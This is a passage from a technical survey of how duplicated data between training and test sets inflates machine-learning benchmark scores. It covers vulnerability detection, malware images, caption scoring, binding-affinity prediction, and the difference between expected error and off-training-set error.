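A large drop is especially hard to interpret when researchers change several parts of a benchmark at once. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a benchmark for detecting security flaws in C and C++ functions, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They trained StarCoder2, a language model for code, on the older Big-Vul benchmark, and its F1 was 68.26% on Big-Vul but 3.09% on PrimeVul. When they trained it on PrimeVul instead, it reached 18.05%.

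PrimeVul differs from Big-Vul in at least four ways. Ding and colleagues merged Big-Vul with three other collections and removed functions that were identical apart from spacing. They replaced the labels because, by an earlier estimate, only 25% of the functions Big-Vul labels vulnerable really are. Their two labelling rules were right 86% and 92% of the time in samples they checked by hand. They put the oldest 80% of the data in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set. The stricter labels also made vulnerable functions rarer, at 2.7% of the test set.

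Exact copies explain only a small part of the fall. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test set had an exact copy in training. Suppose StarCoder2 detected all of these and would have missed them all without the copies. Suppose also that it raised no false alarms, which makes the loss in F1 as large as possible. Its F1 of 68.26% would then mean that it detected 51.8% of the vulnerable functions. Without the copies it would have detected 39.1%, for an F1 of 56%, still far above 18%.

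Leakage may have contributed more than that, because this calculation leaves out close variants. Ding and colleagues found many updates that fixed the same flaw in several functions, which a random split then divided between the training and test sets. Splitting PrimeVul by date and keeping each update's functions together removes this leak, but it also tests the model on newer code. In JavaVulBench, splitting by date cut UniXcoder's F1 by more than half, even though the random split had no close copies to remove.

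The rarity of vulnerable functions can also lower F1 on its own. Suppose a detector finds half of all vulnerable functions and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones. If 10% of the functions are vulnerable, its F1 is 60%. If 2.7% are, its F1 is 45%, although it is just as good at telling the two kinds apart. Ding and colleagues gave vulnerable functions more weight in training, which improved F1 only slightly, but reweighting doesn't remove the effect of the class mix on F1. StarCoder2's accuracy rose from 96.20% on Big-Vul to 97.09% on PrimeVul, because a model can get high accuracy on PrimeVul by calling nearly every function harmless.

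Ding and colleagues conclude that Big-Vul greatly overestimates what these models can do. The results support this for detecting flaws in newer code, where the retrained models still did poorly. They don't show how much of the 50-point difference came from duplicates, because measuring that would require testing the four changes separately.

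## Experiments that separate memorization from other causes

Inflation, p · (L − L₀), depends on L₀, the score the model would have got on the leaked items if it had not trained on copies of them. Researchers can estimate L₀ by training a second model without the copies, or by measuring the original model's score on clean items that resemble the leaked ones. Each method rules out some of the other causes of a score drop.

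### Deleting the same amount of other data

Deleting copies from the training set also makes it smaller, which can lower the score on its own. To measure this effect, researchers train a size-matched control model after deleting the same number of examples at random, which leaves nearly all the copies in place. If the smaller training set explains the drop, the control's score should fall as much as that of the model trained without copies.

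*Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training* (Weck and Serra, 2023) used this control on SoundDesc, a collection of 32,979 BBC sound recordings with written descriptions. A model ranks the test recordings for each description, and its score is the share of descriptions for which it ranks the right recording first. Of the 23,085 training recordings, 1,388 duplicated or overlapped with a validation or test recording.

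| Training data | Score on all test recordings | Score on the 648 leaked recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,388 recordings deleted at random, three versions | 29.8% to 30.2% | 49.7% to 50.4% |
| The 1,388 copies deleted | 26.6% | 21.6% |

Deleting the copies from the training set lowered the overall score by 4.7 points, and random deletion lowered it by about 1.3, so the smaller training set explains less than a third of the drop. The last column also gives an estimate of 21.6% for L₀, which is below the same model's overall score. The leaked recordings were therefore harder than the rest, and deleting them from the test set instead of the training set would have understated the inflation.

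Weck and Serra had no such control for a stricter split, which also kept recordings with the same date, recordist and topic on the same side of the split. The score fell from 27.3% on their clean split to 20.4%. Shared background noise may have helped the model on the clean split. But the stricter split also puts whole recording sessions into the test set, and picking the right recording is harder when several others come from the same session.

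Comparing targeted deletion with random deletion can also show which data a model memorizes. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that a small language model fine-tuned on computer code had a memorization rate of 3.71%. Deleting the 10% of sequences that a classifier ranked as most at risk of memorization, then fine-tuning again, cut the rate to 1.86%, while deleting a random 10% cut it only to 3.65%.

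### Seven malware benchmarks retrained

Larson and Leach retrained two pretrained convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a pretrained transformer, ViT-B/16, on random and clean splits of seven malware-image benchmarks. For the clean splits, they kept one image from each near-duplicate group and divided the remaining images within each malware family. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins.

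| Benchmark | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malimg | 0.49 ± 0.57 | −0.12 ± 1.77 | 0.61 ± 2.63 |
| Dumpware10 | 1.30 ± 1.44 | 1.25 ± 2.20 | 1.76 ± 3.70 |
| AndroDex | 3.65 ± 1.00 | 4.95 ± 4.88 | 5.31 ± 5.29 |
| Virus-MNIST | 5.25 ± 2.03 | 5.09 ± 1.00 | 5.31 ± 1.38 |
| MaleVis | 6.12 ± 2.45 | 5.51 ± 2.51 | 5.91 ± 1.08 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 8.44 ± 1.93 | 7.88 ± 1.53 | 8.28 ± 2.20 |
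| MOTIF | 10.52 ± 2.23 | 11.43 ± 4.67 | 10.85 ± 11.60 |

The three networks lost similar amounts on each benchmark, so the drops aren't specific to one design. Some margins of error are wide because most figures come from only three runs with different random seeds. On AndroDex, Larson and Leach measured a ResNet-50 drop of 2.85 ± 4.75 points after three runs and 3.65 ± 1.00 after ten.

The score drop on Malimg is small even though about a third of its test images leak in a random split. ResNet-50 scored 99.11% on the clean split, so leaked copies could barely raise its score. Under the limit p · (1 − C), deleting the leaked images from the test could lower the score by at most about 0.3 points. For Dumpware10, where 14.6% of the published test images leak, the limit is about half a point.

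To check whether a change in the mix of families caused the drops, Larson and Leach also calculated macro-F1, which gives every family equal weight. ResNet-50's macro-F1 fell significantly on the same five benchmarks as its accuracy, with drops ranging from 4.3 points on AndroDex to 15.1 on Virus-MNIST.

### Comparing leaked and clean items within one run

Researchers can avoid retraining by scoring one model separately on leaked and clean test items. Both scores come from the same training run, so differences in training data, settings or random seed can't explain a gap between them. The gap could still arise because the leaked items are easier.

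Reweighting the clean images to match the class mix of the leaked ones removes the part of the score gap that comes from the difference in mix. Suppose 80% of the leaked images belong to family A and 20% to family B, while the clean images are evenly divided. The model gets 90% of the clean images in A right and 50% of those in B, for a clean score of 70%. Reweighted to the leaked images' mix, the clean score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If the model gets 98% of the leaked images right, reweighting reduces the gap from 28 points to 16.

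With random splits, Larson and Leach's networks got 94% to 100% of the leaked images right on every benchmark. After reweighting, the gap was 4.8 points on AndroDex, 14.4 on Virus-MNIST, 20.4 on MaleVis, 20.8 on MalNet-Tiny and 32.9 on MOTIF. On Malimg and Dumpware10, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The reweighted clean score estimates L₀, so multiplying the gap by the share of leaked items estimates the inflation. On the published MalNet-Tiny split, 36.2% of the test images leak and the gap was 22.0 points. On the published MaleVis split, 50.6% leak and the gap was 15.8 points. Both imply an inflation of about 8 points, close to the drops of 8.4 and 6.1 points that Larson and Leach got by retraining on their own splits.

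For MOTIF, the two methods agree less well. Fewer than a quarter of its images have a duplicate anywhere in the collection, so a 33-point gap implies an inflation of no more than about 8 points, but the score dropped by 10.5. This difference is within the margins of error, but some of the drop may have another cause, such as having fewer training images of each family.

Even after reweighting by family, images within a family can differ in difficulty. If the leaked images are the more typical ones, the gap overstates the effect of the copies.

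### A failed size control and its replacement

Deduplication left MaleVis with 4,757 training images, so Larson and Leach also needed to control for size. They first drew a training set of the same size at random from all images outside the clean test set. The network scored 85.2% on the clean test when trained on this random set, compared with 90.3% when trained on one image per group.

Copies of test images may still help despite this result, because the random training set differed from the deduplicated one in two ways. It had fewer distinct images because some were repeated, which would lower the score, but it could also contain copies of test images, which would raise it. A single score can't separate these effects, so Larson and Leach rejected the control.

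The second control compared training sets of equal size with and without repeated images. It kept the clean test set, and both kinds of training set excluded every image that had a duplicate in the test set. Training with repeats was not significantly better at any of four sizes, and at full size it was 4.7 points worse on MaleVis and 2.2 points worse on both MalNet-Tiny and MOTIF.

They also trained the network on all the remaining images at once. This gave it the same groups as the deduplicated training set, but 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the original accuracy on the random split and with the accuracy from a repeat of the earlier runs, which used one training image per group.

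| Benchmark | Random split | Clean split, one image per group | Clean split, all copies kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaleVis | 96.4% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.3% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| MOTIF | 63.4% | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| AndroDex | 96.3% | 92.6% | 93.9% |

Extra copies of training images don't restore the original accuracy. Larson and Leach conclude that the drop comes from the test images that had copies in the training set, not from the smaller training set.

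The one remaining difference between the random and clean splits is how many distinct programs their training sets cover. The clean split puts 80% of the groups in training. A random split puts 80% of the unique images in training, along with at least one member of 96% of the pairs. This wider coverage could raise accuracy on clean test images as well. The comparison within one run doesn't have this problem, because it uses a single training set.

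### Fewer copies or newer malware

Neither control applies to Larson and Leach's date-based split of MOTIF, where accuracy was 25 points lower than on random splits with the same mix of families. They trained on programs that appeared up to January 2020 and tested on 299 from February 2020 to May 2021, so the test programs were both newer and less often duplicated in the training set.

A rough calculation suggests that the missing copies explain only a small part of the drop. The leaked share was about 16 percentage points lower in the date-based split. If a copy raises accuracy on an image by 33 points, as the gap within one run suggests, the missing copies would account for about 5 of the 25 points. The other 20 would come from changes in the malware, including the loss of older relatives too different to count as near-duplicates. Training on a random split with the same low share of leaked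 images would test this.

### Difference-in-differences

Removing copies of test items from the training data may make a model slightly worse at everything. To correct for this, researchers can compare models trained with and without the copies, subtracting their score gap on clean items from their gap on duplicated items in the same test. This method is called difference-in-differences.

Zhang and colleagues used it on Pearl, a program that learns to score image captions from a collection of human ratings called Spica. Spica's training set contains 68.4% of the test examples in another collection, Polaris, nearly always with identical ratings. They measured performance with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the program puts two examples in the same order as people did, counting only pairs that people rated differently. Multiplied by 100, τ is near 0 for random scores and rises as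 the program and people agree on more pairs.

With its published training set, Pearl scored 61.32 on the Polaris test. After Zhang and colleagues deleted every training example that also occurred in a test set, 13.7% of the total, it scored 57.61. They then calculated the gain from the published training set separately for each group g of test examples:

Δ(g) = τ(published training set, g) − τ(deduplicated training set, g)

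The gain specific to duplicated examples is the difference between two of these gains:

I = Δ(duplicated examples) − Δ(examples with unseen images)

For Pearl, the gain was 6.45 points on the duplicated examples and 1.20 on the unseen images, which gives I = 5.24, with a 95% interval from 4.08 to 6.42. I applies only to the duplicated examples. Multiplying it by their share of the test wouldn't give the inflation of the overall score, because τ also compares examples across groups.

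The deleted examples may also have been unusually useful for training. A similarity-matched control tests for this by deleting similar examples instead. Zhang and colleagues deleted the same number of examples as in the deduplication, matched on the number of ratings, the range of scores and whether they had human-written reference captions. None of these examples appeared in any test set, so all the duplicates stayed in the training data.

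The table compares each model with the model trained on deduplicated data. It includes DENEB, another caption-scoring program, whose training set contains 50.2% of the Polaris test set.

| Program and training set | Gain on duplicated examples | Gain on unseen images | Difference, I | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearl, as published | 6.45 | 1.20 | 5.24 | 4.08 to 6.42 |
| Pearl, similar examples deleted | 7.37 | 0.18 | 7.19 | 6.09 to 8.31 |
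| DENEB, as published | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.76 |
| DENEB, random examples deleted | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.67 |

The matched version of Pearl had no more training data than the deduplicated one, but it kept the whole advantage on duplicated examples and had almost none on unseen images, so neither the amount of data nor its measured type can explain the gain. For DENEB, the gain specific to duplicated examples was below one point and may be zero.

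Other test examples showed an image from the training set with a different caption. Pearl's gain on these was almost exactly zero, but they left little room for a gain. In 84% of them, the caption had the lowest possible rating, so most comparisons were ties and the rest were easy. Among examples with higher ratings, the gain was 2.6 points for training images with different captions, 2.2 for unseen images and 6.9 for duplicated examples. Having only the image in the training set made no detectable difference, although the test could have missed an effect of a few points.

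Zhang and colleagues couldn't retrain a third program, Rigel, because its developers had released only the finished model and the code to run it. Instead, they compared Rigel with a general model that had never trained on the ratings. Rigel's lead over that model was not significantly larger on duplicated examples than on unseen images. But for Pearl, this comparison had recovered only about half of the known effect, so it could also have missed an effect of a few points for Rigel.

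### More passes over the same examples

If a model's score rises because it memorizes test items, the score should rise further with each epoch, or pass over the training data. Medical researchers call this a dose-response relationship. Zhang and colleagues scored Pearl after every epoch and compared the runs that included the duplicates with those that didn't.

On the duplicated examples, the gap between runs with and without the duplicates was 2.5 points after the first epoch, 7.3 after the third and 10.4 after the fifth. The last figure is less certain because only one run of each kind lasted five epochs, whereas 11 of the 12 runs reached the third. The runs without duplicates stayed between 28 and 30 points throughout. On the other Polaris examples, all the runs stayed within half a point of one another.

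A lack of useful training data is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would have to make the deduplicated model fall further behind with each epoch only on the test examples that the other model had seen. On Composite, an older benchmark with almost no duplicates in the training data, the gap stayed between 0.5 and 1.1 points.

The number of epochs also affects published scores. Pearl's training code keeps the version with the best validation score, but this score varied by at most 0.5 points between the epochs of a run. A small random difference can therefore determine whether researchers publish a version with 2 points of inflation on the duplicated examples or one with 10.

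Researchers can also vary how much a model memorizes without changing its training data. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) added a penalty that discourages memorization. The penalty lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on ciFAIR-100, which replaces the leaked test images with new ones. This suggests that part of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-100 had come from memorizing duplicates.

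### Why equal overlap can cause unequal inflation

DENEB's training set contained half of the Polaris test set with the same average ratings, so different labels can't explain its small gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from Pearl. Spica stores every rating as a separate example, so Pearl trained on each duplicated image and caption an average of 6.4 times per epoch, while DENEB trained on each only once. The two programs may also differ in how easily they memorize.

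They tested both ideas by cross-fitting. They divided the images in a training set into five parts and trained five models, each without one part. For any training example, four models had seen its image and one had not. The effect of having seen the examples in a group is

E = (average τ of the four models that saw each example) − (τ of the model that did not)

All five models had the same design and about the same amount of data, so neither design nor data size can explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues applied this method to three learners: ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights; a three-layer neural network; and the network behind Polos, an older caption-scoring program. The table shows the effect on duplicated test examples.

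| Training set and test set | Training copies per duplicated caption | Ridge regression | Three-layer network | Polos network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spica, tested on Polaris | 6.4 | 2.1 | 8.4 | – |
| Nebula, tested on Polaris | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Polaris, tested on Spica | 6.4 | 3.2 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Polaris, tested on Nebula | 6.4 | 5.6 | 21.4 | 10.9 |

The three-layer network always gained more than ridge regression from the same duplicates. As a check, Zhang and colleagues calculated the same effect for images that none of the five models had seen. The effect should be zero for these images, and it was never more than 0.4 points from zero.

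*MultiMem* (2026) also reports that larger versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, memorized more of the same training data. But a model doesn't need many parameters to memorize. In the malware study, one simple method gave each image the label of the training image with the most similar perceptual hash. On the five benchmarks with significant drops, its accuracy fell by 17 to 34 points on the clean splits, compared with 4 to 11 for ResNet-50.

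The evidence on repetition is less direct. The three-layer network gained 8.4 points from Spica's repeated examples and 3.2 from Nebula's single ones, but the two collections differ in other ways, including size. Spica has about twelve times as many training examples. *MultiMem* reports that models of the same size memorize more when they have less training data, which would favour a larger effect in Nebula. The effect was larger in Spica, which is some evidence that repetition matters. Ridge regression gained almost the same from both, so repetition may matter little for a model that can hardly fit individual examples.

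How the test is scored also matters. With the same training set and the same number of copies, the three-layer network gained twice as much on Nebula's test as on Spica's. A likely reason is that Nebula's test uses each caption's average rating, which a model can learn to reproduce, while Spica's uses individual ratings, which often disagree.

### Large image collections with little or no effect

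Two earlier studies by Google researchers found almost no effect from duplicates in JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million web images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pretrained a network on JFT-300M and fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark. Of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, 5,536 had a near-duplicate in JFT-300M. Removing those images from the test set raised the network's accuracy from 79.2% to 79.3%.

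These scores imply that the network classified about 78% of the duplicated images correctly, no higher than its accuracy on the other images. A network trained only on ImageNet scored 77.5% with and without the duplicated images, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to have hidden an effect of the copies.

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) tested a larger network in two ways. Deleting 6,470 near-duplicates from the ImageNet test set changed the network's accuracy from 87.8% to 87.9%. They also deleted the near-duplicates of all their test sets from JFT-300M and pretrained the network again, and it scored 87.5% on the full ImageNet test set. They had deleted fewer than 50,000 of the 300 million training images, so the smaller training set was hardly a concern.

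These results probably occurred because JFT-300M contained the test images but not their ImageNet labels. It has its own 18,291 categories, and an algorithm assigned the labels, about 20% of them wrongly. In Spica, by contrast, the copied captions came with the ratings that the test used as answers. The Google results therefore show that seeing the test images without their answers gave little advantage, but they don't show that leaked answers are harmless.

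Some of the results also come from tests where the network had little room to improve. Kolesnikov and colleagues found 435 near-duplicates among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, but their network scored 99.3% on the rest. Even if it got every duplicate right, deleting them could lower its score by only 0.03 points. On CIFAR-100, deleting 491 duplicates lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 93.4%. The drop could have been at most 0.3 points, so the network got nearly all the duplicates right. But it still scored 93.5% when pretrained without the copies, so it probably would have got most of them right anyway.

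### An Android study with copies in both conditions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection* that duplicates had a limited effect on malware detectors trained on labelled apps. They described each app by a list of features, such as the permissions it requests. They removed apps with duplicate program code from Drebin, a collection of 5,560 malicious apps, leaving 3,559. They compared this set with 3,559 apps drawn at random from the original collection, adding the same number of harmless apps to each.

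The detector's F1 for malware was 96.8% with the duplicates and 95.7% without them. In six such comparisons on the Drebin and AMD collections, the duplicates raised F1 by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The number of apps was the same with and without duplicates, so the size of the training set did not cause the difference.

But many apps in the deduplicated data still had identical feature lists, which were the detector's input. In the version of Drebin without repeated code, 26.7% of the malicious apps had the same feature list as another app, compared with 56.7% in the random version. The experiment therefore compared data with more duplicates to data with fewer, and probably understated the effect of removing them all. The effect also looks small because scores were near 96%, but the 1.1-point gain on Drebin was about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

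Larson and Leach offer another explanation for the weak effect, that lists of features contain fewer duplicates than images do. This fits MOTIF, where the feature lists had few near-duplicates and their scores didn't drop, while scores on images of the same programs fell 10.5 points. But repeated feature lists were common in Drebin, so the explanation doesn't fit that dataset.

A later study of Android malware, *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), found a larger effect. It removed apps with very similar features, which eliminated almost half of the malware, and most detectors then scored lower. This may be partly because the remaining apps were harder to classify.

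### Copies that nobody assigned at random

Difference-in-differences assumes that, apart from memorization, removing the copies would affect duplicated and clean items equally. This could be false, because the creators of a collection don't choose reused items at random. The duplicated captions in Polaris all had several ratings, and only 3% of those ratings were the lowest possible, compared with 24% for unseen images. When Zhang and colleagues left out the lowest ratings, the specific gain was still 4.74 points, so the difference in ratings explains little of the gain. However, the groups may differ in ways nobody measured, and Zhang and colleagues write that their results support memorization but don't prove it.

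Researchers could remove this doubt by choosing at random which test items to put in the training data. Cross-fitting comes close, since it leaves a different part of the images out of each model's training for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. But it requires training new models, and Zhang and colleagues used it on simpler learners, not on Pearl itself. Because the data is divided by image, each model trains on an image with all its captions and ratings or on none of them, so the effect combines remembering a rating with becoming familiar with the image.

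Missed copies make the measured gap too small in all these designs, just as they do in a simple comparison of scores before and after removal. Even a randomized experiment would measure only the average effect of a training method. Pearl's inflation on the duplicated examples more than doubled between the first and third epochs, so an estimate from new runs may not apply to the particular model version behind a published score.

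## What the original score was an estimate of

A model's original score may be accurate even if the model memorized test items. An answer recalled from training is still correct, and users who often bring the model cases it trained on will benefit from its memory. For those users, the original score could be a better guide than the score on the clean split.

### The argument from natural repetition

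The case for keeping the copies has four steps:

1. A random test set estimates how well a model will do on fresh cases from the population that the data came from.
2. Some populations repeat themselves, so a fresh case is sometimes a copy of a training case.
3. A random split of data from such a population puts copies on both sides about as often as fresh cases would repeat the training data.
4. Removing the copies makes the test unlike the population, so the clean score is a biased estimate of performance there.

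The argument applies well to a spam filter. Spammers send the same message many times, so the filter keeps receiving messages that were in its training data. Testing it only on new messages would understate how much spam it stops.

However, the argument holds only if repeats in the data reflect repeats in the world. Many of the copies in VulRepair's data and among the cheese photographs come from how researchers collected the data, so they don't show how often users will meet the same flaw or photograph again. The solar cells with identical recipes are real repeats, because laboratories made each cell separately.

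Even real repeats can be rarer in use than in the benchmark. A random split mixes old and new examples, so a model may be trained on a later version of a program and tested on an earlier one. When Larson and Leach split the MOTIF malware collection by date, a far smaller share of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set than when they split it at random. The date split matches the situation of someone who trains a detector today and runs it on tomorrow's malware.

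The argument also doesn't justify a paper's claim of success on unseen cases, because results on repeated cases can't support that claim, however common those cases are in practice.

### Expected error and off-training-set error

The original score estimates expected error, the average error on fresh cases, including any that repeat the training data. Off-training-set error is the error rate on cases that did not occur in the training data. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, define the two for a trained model h, a fresh input X and its correct answer Y:

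expected error: E = Pr[h(X) ≠ Y]

off-training-set error: E_off = Pr[h(X) ≠ Y, given that X is not in the training data]

Expected error is a weighted average of the error on repeated cases and the error on new ones, just as the score on a partly leaked test averages over both kinds. If a fresh case repeats a training input with probability q, expected error and off-training-set error can therefore differ by at most q. For the program that stores mushroom photographs and guesses on any it hasn't stored, q is 30%, the expected error is 35% and the off-training-set error is 50%.

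Nobody knows q exactly, but the training data give some evidence about it. Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, has 4,177 examples and no repeated inputs. If fresh cases often repeated old ones, some of these examples would probably repeat one another. The chance of finding no repeat among n examples is at most about e^(−nQ²/2), where Q is the combined probability of the n most common inputs. For Abalone, that bound is below 5% if Q exceeds 0.038. The training data can't contain more than n different inputs, so q is no larger than Q.

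Roos and colleagues extended this reasoning to data with repeats. The table gives their 95% limits on the difference between the two errors for five standard datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Repeated inputs | Limit on the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 3.8 points |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 9.6 points |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 80 | 35.1 points |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 65.0 points |
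| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 100 points |

The distinction hardly matters unless there are many repeats, in which case the limit is nearly uninformative and researchers have to measure both errors. The limit also assumes independent draws and counts only exact repeats, so a recompressed photograph would count as unseen.

Researchers disagree about which error better measures learning. Grossman, Knill and Wolpert (1995), in *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers*, object that expected error gives a program credit for memorizing its training set. They add that some applications, such as predicting protein structures for drug design, involve only unseen cases.

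Low off-training-set error, meaning low error on cases outside the training set, is hard to guarantee. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning methods, each has the lower off-training-set error on, loosely speaking, as many possible problems as the other. Suppose there are only four possible cases, each with the answer yes or no, and a program has trained on three. If both answers to the fourth are equally likely whatever the other three answers are, every program has an even chance of getting it right. To expect better, we have to assume some connection between seen and unseen cases.

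Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that without such an assumption, a guarantee about expected error does not give one about off-training-set error, even if the training set is a tiny part of all possible cases. Roos and colleagues do convert one guarantee into the other. The two results seem to conflict because they hold different things fixed. Roos and colleagues fix one unknown problem and ask how often a random training set would mislead, whereas Wolpert fixes the training set we have and asks which problems could have produced it. Roos and colleagues accept his theorems but consider some of the conclusions people draw from them too pessimistic.

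*Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (Baxter, 1999) objects to off-training-set error because the test population changes with the training data. Adding a case to training removes it from the test, so an average over many training sets doesn't describe performance on any fixed population. If the test population is fixed, Wolpert's theorem requires it to share no cases with the training population, which Baxter compares to training a network on handwritten characters and testing it on faces. He accepts off-training-set error as a reasonable measure for a single training set, which is the usual situation with a benchmark. But two models trained on different data have different unseen cases, so their off-training-set scores may be based on different questions.

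### When duplicated code belongs in the test

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) argues that whether a model's test set should include duplicates depends on the model's intended use. A code-completion tool suggests what a programmer will type next. Programmers copy and paste repeated code instead of typing it out, so the tool rarely has to complete a duplicate, and its test set shouldn't include any.

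A tool that restores meaningful variable names to obfuscated code may need the duplicates. The developers of one such tool, JsNice, told Allamanis that people often submit code bundled with parts of common libraries, in various versions. Recognising libraries seen in training is then part of the tool's task, and Allamanis agrees that duplicates belong in both the training and test data for this use.

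He measured the difference on JavaScript-150k, a collection of program files. He trained each model once, with duplicates left in the training data. He then tested it on a mix of files with and without near-duplicates in that data, and again on only the files without them.

| Model and task | With duplicated files | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small language model, next word or symbol | 55.1% | 49.1% |
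| The same model, names only | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| JsNice, variable names | 55.0% | 34.4% |

The relevant JsNice score for new code is 34.4%. For a service that receives many bundled libraries, 55.0% may be closer. It would be exactly right only if submissions repeated the training data as often as the test files did.

The duplication rate has to be measured in the units that the score averages over, which for JsNice are variables rather than files. Allamanis estimates that about 24% of test files would have a near-duplicate in training under a similar random split. If those files also contained 24% of the variables, they could raise JsNice's score by at most 16 points, even if it named every variable in them correctly. The actual gap is 20.6 points, so the duplicated files must contain at least 31% of the variables.

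How to count repeats within the test set also depends on how the model will be used. Suppose a test has 60 distinct files plus 40 extra copies of one of them. A model that gets 30 of the distinct files right, including the copied one, scores 70% on the full test but 50% on distinct files. Allamanis suggests giving each example a weight of 1/c, where c is the number of times it appears, so that each distinct file counts once. This makes sense if the copies come from careless collection, but if users encounter that file 41 times as often as any other, the unweighted score describes their experience better.

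### One model at several repeat rates

Researchers who have separate scores for repeated and new cases can calculate the expected score for any repeat rate. VulRepair fixed an estimated 68% of the functions that had a copy in its training data and 13% of the others. If a share q of the functions it receives are repeats, and they are like those in the benchmark, its expected success is

q · 68% + (1 − q) · 13%

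The table compares this with a lookup program that stores every training function with its fix, returns the stored fix when given that function again, and otherwise fails. The comparison assumes that a repeated function always has the same reference fix.

| Share of repeated functions | VulRepair | Lookup program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49%, as in the benchmark | 40% | 49% |
| 25% | 27% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
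| 0% | 13% | 0% |

VulRepair's original score of about 40% would therefore be right for a team with half its flawed functions already in the training data. But that team could do better with the lookup program, which outscores VulRepair whenever more than about 29% of the functions are repeats. The team could also use both, looking up the repeats and sending only new functions to the model. Its success rate would then depend on VulRepair's 13% score on new functions, so even this team should use the clean score to choose a repair model.

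This reasoning is weaker for near-duplicates. If a copied function has new variable names, the stored fix won't fit without changes, and a model that can adapt it does something that an exact lookup can't.

### PDBbind CleanSplit

Allamanis recommends including a simple memorizing program among the baselines, because if it does surprisingly well, the benchmark may contain duplicates. A study of drug-design models used such a baseline and also measured how the models performed on new cases.

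Binding-affinity models predict how tightly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. Developers usually train them on PDBbind, a database of protein–ligand complexes with known structures and measured binding strengths, and test how well they generalize on CASF-2016, a set of 285 complexes. CASF-2016 contains five ligands for each of 57 proteins, so it is not a random sample of the database. The argument that overlap between the training and test data reflects natural repetition therefore fails, because it assumes a random sample.

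Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, searched the training data for complexes similar to those in CASF-2016 and an earlier version of the benchmark. Their filter deleted a training complex if it met all three of these conditions for some test complex:

- The proteins have similar shapes, with a TM score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
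- The ligands have similar structures and positions. If T is their structural similarity, from 0 to 1, and r is the distance between their positions after the proteins are aligned, then T + (1 − r) is above 0.8.
- The binding strengths differ by no more than 1 on the pK scale, which means a factor of ten.

The second condition lets greater similarity in one respect offset less in the other. Ligands with T = 0.9 match if r is below 1.1, while those with T = 0.6 match only if r is below 0.8. The filter also deleted complexes that had nearly the same ligand as a test complex (T above 0.9) and a similar binding strength, regardless of the protein.

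The search found nearly 600 matches involving 49% of the test complexes. Graber and colleagues deleted 711 of the 18,623 training complexes. They then used stricter thresholds to remove another 1,451 that were redundant within the training set, and called the result PDBbind CleanSplit.

The condition on binding strength could make the clean test too hard. For each test complex, the filter removes close relatives with a similar binding strength but keeps those with a different one. Graber and colleagues kept them because they show how a small structural change can alter binding. But a model that relies on a test complex's nearest relatives will now be misled by most of them.

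The researchers wanted to retrain the best published models on the filtered data, but could retrain only two, Pafnucy and GenScore. The obstacles for the others were missing code, code that could run a model but not train it, missing instructions and private training data. The table gives root-mean-square errors on CASF-2016 in pK units, where lower is better. GEMS is the researchers' own model. The lookup averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes.

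| Method | Original training data | CleanSplit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup, similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Lookup, similar ligands only | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Graber and colleagues retrained Pafnucy, a 2018 model, on a newer version of PDBbind, and its error of 1.046 was the lowest of any model tested on the whole benchmark. When it was trained on CleanSplit, its error rose by 42%, nearly to the lookup's error with the original data. The 12% reduction in training data probably explains only a small part of this increase. Pafnucy still did better than the lookup on the same filtered data, so it had learned more than the lookup could provide. GenScore's error rose much less, to 1.362.

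The last row of the table is further evidence that models can do well on the original test by using shortcuts. Binding strength depends on both molecules, yet GEMS did better with only the ligand than the lookup did with both. The protein mattered much more after the data was filtered, when leaving it out raised the error from 1.308 to 1.572.

### Better predictions for independent complexes

For 144 of the 285 test complexes, the filter found no match in the original training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on the original data and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit. Both errors are for the same complexes, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the improvement.

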